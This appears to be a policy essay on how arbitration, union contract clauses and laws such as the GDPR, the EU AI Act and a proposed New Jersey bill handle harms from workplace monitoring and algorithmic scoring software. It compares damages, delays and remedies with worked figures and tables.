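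A high volume of cases did not stop managers from repeating the same violations. In Chicago, supervisors missed meetings with the letter carriers' union and paid settlements late, which led to new grievances about the old ones. An arbitrator eventually ordered the Postal Service to pay the union's local branch $2,500 for each violation of a settlement or earlier decision. These payments rose from $196,000 in 2022 to $6.2 million in 2024, which is about 2,500 violations that year.

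The penalty did not work quickly, and it gave the union a reason to look for violations. Payments over unanswered requests for information in the wider district rose tenfold in the same period. Eventually the district appointed a new postmaster for Chicago, replaced managers at the worst sites and set up a team to track the union's requests. Payments for breaking earlier settlements then fell by 76% in a year. The penalty probably helped force those changes, though the inspector general does not separate its effect from theirs.

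Houston mail carriers receive extra pay for delivering after 5 p.m. under an agreement more than 30 years old. The pay was meant to push managers to finish earlier, but the district later moved the carriers' start to 9 a.m., which virtually guarantees the payment for a full eight-hour day. The payments have become an ordinary running cost, totaling $6.2 million in 2025. An employer could treat damages over its software the same way if the software brought in more than the damages cost.

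### What damages are worth to an employer

The $100 that each Coach Canada driver received and the $4,000 that each Rehn worker received would affect an employer's choices very differently. For 200 workers, the totals are $20,000 and $800,000. If a monitoring system recovered all five lost minutes per shift in the earlier example of 200 warehouse workers, the employer would gain $100,000 a year, or about $267,000 over the 974 days that an award takes on average in Quebec. That gain is larger than the first total and smaller than the second.

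| | $100 each | $4,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Total damages | $20,000 | $800,000 |
| Time the system needs to earn that back | About 10 weeks | 8 years |
| Employer's position when the award arrives | $247,000 ahead | $533,000 behind |

The smaller sum would not deter an employer, which would profit even if it were certain to lose. The larger sum would deter it only if the union were likely enough to challenge the system and win. An employer that put this risk at one in four would expect to pay $200,000, less than the $267,000 the system had already saved. The break-even risk is about one in three.

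These figures leave out software costs and legal fees, and few systems recover every lost minute. However, arbitrators set damages mainly to compensate workers for harm, which does not increase with the employer's gains. An order to switch the system off is usually the greater threat because it ends the savings permanently, so the timing of that order matters more than a few hundred dollars per worker.

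### Deciding many cases at once

A policy grievance reduces the volume of cases because the union challenges the threshold once instead of contesting 2,600 letters. If the ruling applies only to the future, old warnings may stay in workers' files, so the union should also ask the arbitrator to cancel discipline based on the invalid rule. Winning may also change little in practice. At the British Columbia liquor warehouse, workers kept to the same three-minute limit after their union won.

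An arbitrator can also decide a large batch of warnings from a sample. Suppose the two sides draw 100 of the 2,600 at random, check them together and find that 65 were wrong. The error rate for the whole batch is very likely between 56% and 74%, so the employer can no longer prove any warning on the balance of probabilities with the flag alone. The arbitrator could cancel them all and let the employer reissue any that it can support with other evidence. Some workers who deserved a warning would escape one, but that would do much less harm than about 1,700 undeserved warnings.

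Sampling works less well for suspensions and dismissals, because the right penalty depends on each worker's record and reasons. The two sides can still agree to arbitrate a few typical cases and use the results to settle the rest.

Ontario offers faster hearings for single grievances. Under section 49 of its labour relations statute, either side can ask for an arbitrator, the minister must appoint one, and the hearing begins within 21 days, according to the Government of Ontario's *Resolving workplace grievances through arbitration*. Expedited cases in Ontario and British Columbia have finished sooner than ordinary ones, without a clear effect on who wins. But the deadline applies only to the start of the hearing, and most of the delay in the Stericycle case came after that point. A 1999 paper for the National Academy of Arbitrators noted that the most experienced arbitrators are seldom free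 at short notice, though the extra work brought new people into the profession. Expedited hearings also do not lower the fee for each case, so they suit a dismissal or an urgent test case better than a large number of warnings.

Interim orders could stop the harm before the final award. The federal *Canada Labour Code* lets arbitrators make whatever interim orders they consider appropriate, while Ontario's statute limits interim orders to procedural matters and rules out interim reinstatement. Arbitrators with the power commonly ask whether there is a serious issue, whether the harm would be hard to repair with money, and which side would suffer more from the order. On that test, a union has a good case against a face scan but a weak one against a scoring program, since an employer can repay lost wages later. Against a scoring program, the union would do better to ask for a narrower order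 that keeps the program running but stops its warnings from counting towards suspension, which would do the employer very little harm if the employer won.

After issuing an award, an arbitrator can "remain seized", which means keeping the power to settle disputes about carrying it out. This suits software because an employer can comply with an award and then change a setting days later. The arbitrator could require the employer to send the union a log of changes every three months, and could hear any objection in a day without the two sides having to choose someone new and explain the system again. The power normally covers only the original dispute, so a new function, such as fatigue scores, would probably need a new grievance. Chicago's $2,500 penalty is a harsher version of the same idea, since it applies to each new breach without a new hearing.

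### When one ruling is enough

Defenders of arbitration can answer that software makes mass disputes easier to resolve. In Chicago, supervisors at each of more than 50 post offices, stations and branches had to learn to answer the union on time. A program that warns workers at 50 sites may have a single threshold, and one order to change it would correct every site by the next morning. On this view the number of warnings hardly matters, because 2,600 letters based on the same invalid rule all raise the same question.

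Automated records can also make violations easier to prove. The postal mechanics' union had only second-hand evidence of threatened warnings. A program's log would list every warning, its date, the score behind it and whether a manager changed anything. Software can also prevent violations. The Postal Service has a tool that tells managers who is entitled to overtime, and at one site grievances fell by 93% over two years after managers began using it. Managers elsewhere avoided the tool because it was optional, hard to use or sometimes wrong.

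The argument about records holds only if the records still exist at the hearing. American cases reach a hearing an average of about 324 days after the grievance, but Coach Canada's vendor kept footage for 90 days. A union should therefore ask the employer to preserve the data on the day it files the grievance.

How many warnings a single ruling can resolve depends on how many share a defect. Unlawful data collection, a secret threshold or a high error rate affects every worker, so one award can deal with it. But an individual excuse, such as stopping for eleven minutes because a scanner jammed, has to be judged separately for each worker. Even if one ruling disposed of 90% of the warehouse's warnings, 260 would remain, which is still more than the union could afford to arbitrate.

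An arbitrator can reduce that remainder by making the employer do the sorting. Many arbitrators already expect employers to hear the worker's side before discipline, so an award could require a supervisor to speak to each worker before a warning counts. At twenty minutes each, 2,600 warnings would take supervisors about 870 hours a year. An employer unwilling to spend that time would have to set the program to warn fewer people.

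## Contract clauses and statutes that fill the gaps

Only workers under a collective agreement can take a dispute about software to a labour arbitrator. They make up about 30% of employees in Canada and 11% in the United States. In the private sector, which includes most warehouses and delivery companies, the shares are about 15% and 7%. Other workers depend on statutes, courts and regulators.

### Workers without a union

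Most non-union employers in Canada may dismiss a worker without proving cause if they give notice or pay in its place. The worker can sue for more money but rarely gets the job back. The main exceptions are federally regulated employers, such as banks and airlines, which need a just reason to dismiss most employees after a year, and employers in Quebec, which face a similar rule after two years. In the United States, an employer can normally dismiss a non-union worker for any reason that no statute forbids, including a low score or a mistaken flag from an algorithm.

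Non-union workers in both countries generally have no one who can rule on whether a scoring system is reasonable. The closest substitute is a complaint to a privacy regulator, such as the one in Quebec that limited Crane Supply's cab cameras, but this is possible only where a privacy statute covers the workplace. According to *Who's Got the Power* (2026), a briefing from the American privacy group EPIC, no US federal privacy law adequately protects workers from employers who use data and predictions to undermine union organizing.

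Platform workers are usually worse off because the companies treat them as contractors. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas in which nearly a third of workers said an algorithm had shut off their account at least once. Nearly half of those workers later cleared their names.

### What American union members report

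A collective agreement may contain nothing about software. For *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) surveyed 1,634 American union members through the polling firm YouGov in January and February 2025. Members were asked whether, to the best of their knowledge, their agreement required the employer to give notice of new monitoring tools, explain how it would use the data, limit what it collects, or let workers see the data, correct it, or dispute decisions based on it.

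Thirty-eight percent of members knew of at least one such clause, and most of them named only one or two. Another 42% did not know whether they had any, and 20% said they had none. Notice was the most common clause, at 23%, followed by explanations at 18%. The right to correct data was the least common, at 12%, although the report's summary lists the right to see data as the least common.

These figures reflect members' beliefs, which the survey did not check against their contracts. Hertel-Fernandez concludes that most members do not think such clauses cover them, but two-thirds of that majority said they did not know. If everyone else answered correctly, the true share of members covered could be between 38% and 80%, or 4% to 9% of all American workers.

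The clauses do not seem to be concentrated in the sectors that use the software most. Retail and manufacturing workers reported above-average monitoring in earlier research, but union members in those sectors were among the least likely to report a clause. There is also no clear evidence that the clauses are spreading. Of members with contracts from 2021 or earlier, 51% reported one, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. Only 158 members had the older contracts, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

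Unions that had prepared to strike and unions that had invited members to bargaining sessions were each about seven percentage points more likely to have a clause. Both differences remained after Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for sector, union and members' characteristics. They do not prove that a strike threat wins clauses, since a union that cares about technology may also be more militant.

Members with a clause were more likely to report that they understood the tracking tools and had a say in how their employer used technology. Limits on data collection had no clear link with either response. This result is a poor measure of the limits' value, because a worker may barely notice a limit until her union relies on it at a hearing.

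### Toronto, Kaiser Permanente and CUPE's guide

In autumn 2026, more than 6,100 staff at the University of Toronto were ready to strike on the day students returned. According to *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026), talks with United Steelworkers Local 1998 had stalled over job security after the university said it would save $20 million by not replacing staff who left. AI became more central to the dispute over the summer. The two sides settled at the last minute, and the new contract includes a letter of intent on AI, one of the first in Canada.

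The letter recognizes a need to protect employee data, have people review employment decisions, offer AI training and monitor how AI affects administrative work. It does not ban any use of AI. Feyisama Adara, a member of the union's bargaining team, called it "the first point on the board". Still, the union got more from the threat of a strike than Ontario's hospital staff got from interest arbitration in August, when the arbitration board refused them a notice clause on AI.

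Canadian arbitrators will enforce a letter of intent if the two sides meant it to form part of the collective agreement and it contains a definite promise. Wexler describes the Toronto letter as language in the collective agreement, so the union is more likely to have trouble showing a definite promise. In its letter, Autoliv said it would not use camera footage to discipline workers over productivity, and the arbitrator could decide what that covered. The Toronto letter, which recognizes a need for human review, is vaguer. If a program rejected an employee's application for promotion without anyone looking at it, the union could cite the letter as evidence that the decision was unreasonable, but it might not win on the letter alone.

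The health company Kaiser Permanente reached a broader agreement in 2025 with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents 62,000 nurses, technicians and other staff. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes it as the first comprehensive agreement in which a major American health employer brought workers into every stage of decisions about AI, from identifying problems to designing tools and training employees. A small, senior task force sets the strategy, and thousands of unit-based teams identify problems that AI could solve.

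Workers who help design a tool can object before anyone sets a threshold. A nurse could point out that a target for finishing patient notes leaves no time for a confused patient, a problem an arbitrator might otherwise hear about two years later. But management can usually go ahead despite such objections. An arbitrator can find that an employer skipped a promised consultation, but cannot normally make the employer follow the workers' advice.

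CUPE's 2025 bargaining guide focuses on decisions about individuals. Its proposal to keep AI out of discipline and discharge is stronger than the UPS contract's ban on discipline based "solely" on tracking, because an employer could not get around it by adding a supervisor's remark. But it mostly strengthens the protection against false accusations that workers already have under just cause, and it does not cover a program that speeds up the work or gives someone the worst route.

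### Which missed harms the clauses reach

The percentages in this table come from the 985 members in Hertel-Fernandez's survey who remembered when their union last negotiated. The survey did not cover the last three clauses.

| Clause | Members reporting it | Missed harm it reaches | Can an arbitrator enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of new tools | 21% | None directly, but the union learns what to challenge | Yes, and a missing notice is easy to prove |
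| Explanation of how the employer will use data | 17% | Inferences from combined data | Yes, if the clause specifies what to explain |
| Limits on collection | 15% | Stress, combined data, discouragement of union activity | Yes, by ordering the employer to stop |
| Access to data | 13% | Group discrimination, if the union sees everyone's records | Yes, though one worker's file shows little |
| Correction of data | 12% | Shifts, routes or pay lost to a wrong score | Yes, through an individual grievance |
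| Right to dispute decisions | 17% | Shifts, routes or pay lost without discipline | Yes, but the arbitrator needs a standard to apply |
| Human review of decisions | – | The same losses | Only if the wording is a firm promise |
| Worker input into design | – | Work pace and stress | Usually only the procedure |
| No AI in discipline | – | None | Yes |

The wording of the right to dispute decisions matters most to workers like the driver who scores 78 and loses one shift a week. If the clause gives her only a right to dispute the schedule, the employer can reply that it applied its formula correctly. A clause requiring the employer to show that the decision was reasonable and rested on accurate data lets the arbitrator examine the formula too.

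None of the six clauses in the survey limits how fast people have to work. A union that wants to prevent strain injuries would have to bargain for such a limit, for example a maximum rate that neither side can raise without a joint test.

### European rules on automated decisions

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, protects contractors as well as employees. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human review and contest the result.

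An employer cannot avoid this rule by adding a manager who approves everything. In a 2023 loan case described in OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026), the EU's Court of Justice held that the decision happened when software produced the credit score, not when bank staff acted on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court decided that the staff who reviewed Uber's decisions to shut off drivers' accounts had played only a token part. By that standard, the hurried reviewer in the earlier example, who confirmed 90% of false alarms, would probably not count as a human decision-maker.

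The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under these rules in 2026, the second-largest penalty under European privacy law (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers when it flagged possible fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, and had permanently closed their accounts if ratings stayed low. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine. The fine would go to the state, so drivers who lost income would have to claim it separately, whereas an arbitrator who found a violation could order back pay in the same award.

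The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is stricter but covers only people who work through digital platforms, about 43 million in the EU. It presumes they are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli explain that platforms must tell workers how automated systems evaluate them, that only a human may suspend or dismiss anyone, and that platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems. Platforms must also provide a private channel through which workers can organize. This addresses workers' fear of contacting a union, which arbitral tests do not take into account.

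Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had enacted parts of it, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Germany had not published a draft, although its upper house had called for one before the deadline, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026). *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports unions' warnings that other countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

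The delay matters to workers because a directive binds governments, and a courier generally cannot rely on it against a private company until her country has passed a law to carry it out. The European Commission can take late countries to court, but that is slow. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in carrying out a directive on whistle-blowers.

The EU's AI Act applies to employers of all kinds and generally classifies systems that carry out an employer's functions as high-risk. Suppliers of these systems will have to meet requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act's bans already apply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The banned practices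 include inferring workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and using biometric data to deduce union membership.

### New Jersey's proposed FAIR Act

The Fair AI Regulations at Work Act, Senate bill S4075, is broader than any one of the European laws, but it is only a proposal. *Not Fired by a Robot* (Gelman, 2026) reports that its sponsors introduced it in May 2026 and that neither the Senate nor the Assembly version had left committee by 27 September. The state's union federation, the AFL-CIO, began a campaign for it on 24 September. The bill would take effect 18 months after passing.

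The bill addresses several harms that arbitrators tend to miss:

- **Work pace.** Employers could not set quotas likely to contribute significantly to harming workers' health and safety, or take action over a quota they had not disclosed in advance.
- **Discrimination and union activity.** Employers could not use monitoring tools or automated systems to infer protected characteristics or union membership.
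- **Hidden patterns.** An independent assessor would have to examine each system before use, and the state would keep the reports in a public registry.
- **Wrong decisions.** Workers could see their data and appeal to a human reviewer. No employment decision could rest "exclusively or determinatively" on AI outputs.

Employers would also have to give workers and their union 60 days' written notice. The word "determinatively" closes the gap that "solely" leaves in the UPS contract.

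The penalties are much larger than typical arbitral damages. A first knowing and willful violation would carry a fine of $1,000 to $5,000 for each affected employee. An employer with 200 affected workers would risk a fine of $200,000 to $1 million, compared with $20,000 in damages at the Coach Canada rate of $100 each. Workers could also sue for reinstatement, back pay and further damages, and vendors would share the liability. An employer that expected to save $267,000 before an award arrived, as in the earlier example, would have a much stronger reason not to install an unlawful system.

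### How the statutes differ from arbitral tests

| | Who is covered | When review happens | Who must prove what | What is banned outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitral tests | Workers under a collective agreement | Usually after the employer has started using the system | Employer proves cause and the need for intrusion; union proves most other breaches | Nothing in general |
| GDPR | Anyone whose data an organization handles in the EU | An assessment before high-risk uses; complaints afterwards | Organization must be able to show that it complied | Significant decisions made solely by software, with exceptions |
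| Platform Work Directive | People working through platforms | Consultation before changes; human review afterwards | Platform must disprove employment | Automated suspension or dismissal; use of data on emotional state |
| AI Act | People subject to AI systems, whatever their contract | Before the system reaches the market, from December 2027 | Supplier shows that the system meets the requirements | Inferring emotions at work, with exceptions; deducing union membership from biometric data |
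| New Jersey's bill | Employees in the state, with or without a union | Before use, with appeals afterwards | Employer obtains the assessment; a worker who sues proves the violation | Monitoring during breaks and leave; unsafe quotas; decisions determined by AI |

The remedies open to the driver who loses a shift each week depend on where she works. In Ontario, without a union, she has almost no claim, because the province's monitoring policy law entitles her only to a copy of the employer's policy. In the EU she could argue that losing a day's pay each week is a significant effect and demand that a person reconsider the decision. Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery platforms Foodinho and Deliveroo about €2.5 million in 2021 over systems that scored riders and allocated work without enough transparency or opportunity to challenge the results. Under New Jersey's bill she could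 appeal to a reviewer who could override the program.

Review before use and arbitration can each catch errors that the other would miss. Review before use is most useful where evidence is hard to obtain later, as with discrimination, because a compulsory assessment makes the employer look for that evidence before anyone loses a shift. An arbitrator can consider what actually happened, including how often managers rejected the system's flags, while an assessor works from forecasts and test data.

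Statutes can also strengthen arbitration, particularly in Canada, where employment statutes form part of every collective agreement. Quebec's privacy statute already requires businesses to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated, and to let them put their case to someone who can review it. Bill C-36, a federal privacy bill, would cover workers in federally regulated industries such as banking, rail and air transport. In October 2026, CUPE asked the federal government to add bans on continuous surveillance, facial and emotion recognition, and automated decisions on discipline and termination. If Parliament agreed, a union at a bank or an airline would have to show only that the employer had broken a ban, not that the practice was disproportionate.

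### The Oxford blueprint

Adams-Prassl's *Regulating AI at Work*, a policy blueprint published at Oxford in June 2026, proposes rules for all employers because the Platform Work Directive leaves "traditional workers" unprotected. One of its eight options would write a proportionality test into law. An employer could use algorithmic management only if the system was strictly necessary for the employment contract, or necessary to meet a legal obligation or protect someone's vital interests. The system would also have to be able to achieve that goal "in a proportionate manner".

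This is stricter than arbitration because employers could not rely on their legitimate interests, which are the arbitrators' starting point. Coach Canada's detection of dangerous driving would probably qualify because of the company's safety duties. A productivity ranking would be harder to justify, since an employer can assign work and pay wages without ranking anyone. The insurer's recording of its claims handlers to train an AI system would almost certainly fail. The devices that Otis used to detect personal trips in company vehicles might also fail, although a labour board accepted them.

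The blueprint does not set out steps for judging proportionality, but arbitral awards could supply them. Lamy's method of making an employer justify each function separately would work as well in a regulator's guidance as in a hearing.

Other options would ban automated dismissal, monitoring of conversations with worker representatives, and monitoring outside work. Employers would have to publish an annual impact assessment and give the full version to worker representatives. Representatives could also bring collective claims and, with workers' consent, obtain their individual data in machine-readable form. The data would help a union find discrimination, but it could be skewed because it would cover only workers who consented. If workers who had lost shifts were more willing to share their records than others, lost shifts would look more common than they were, and the data could show a false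 difference between age groups or hide a real one.

### Cost, delay and rigidity

Employers object that compulsory assessments cost money even where a system does no harm. Small firms would pay the most per worker. If an independent assessment cost $40,000, an employer with 2,000 workers would pay $20 per worker and one with 25 would pay $1,600. Similar concerns about competitiveness helped delay the AI Act. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* reports that Arba Kokalari, who led work on the changes in the European Parliament, defended them as a way to keep technology companies building in Europe.

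It would be sensible for a vendor to pay for one assessment of its product and for each employer to assess only its own settings and workforce. Involving workers early can also save money. Adams-Prassl cites BT Group, a telecommunications company that designed a program for assigning repair jobs with input from the workers who would use it. The company achieved the savings it wanted, and workers kept a say in their schedules. But this is one success chosen by a supporter of regulation, so it does not show what the average employer would gain.

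Delay is a stronger objection when a system protects people. New Jersey's bill would make a bus company wait 60 days, plus the time for an assessment, before switching on a fatigue alarm. An exception for urgent safety measures would solve most of this problem, if the employer had to finish the assessment soon afterwards and could not use the data for discipline in the meantime. For ordinary scoring software, 60 days is short compared with the 974 days a Quebec grievance takes on average. Legislation is often slower still. The AI Act's employment duties will start 16 months late, and most EU countries have missed a deadline they had two years to meet.

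Fixed rules can also forbid practices that an arbitrator would sensibly allow. New Jersey's ban on monitoring workers during meal breaks could, read literally, prohibit visible cameras in a lunchroom, although an arbitrator let one employer keep such cameras after they helped it investigate a fight. Wexler reports that Canadian employers resist AI clauses because the technology is changing too fast and nobody yet knows its effects.

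That argument is persuasive against rules about particular devices, which soon become outdated, but weaker against rules about decisions. A rule that a person must decide on every dismissal applies whether the employer uses a punch clock, a camera or a language model. Similarly, the letter carriers' 2011 settlement covers projection tools that the Postal Service had not yet built. Bans also suit harms that money cannot repair, such as handing over a face scan, and workers who have no union to argue about proportionality for them. Where the harm depends on the settings, as with most scoring systems, a general duty to justify the measure can better account for the facts of each case.
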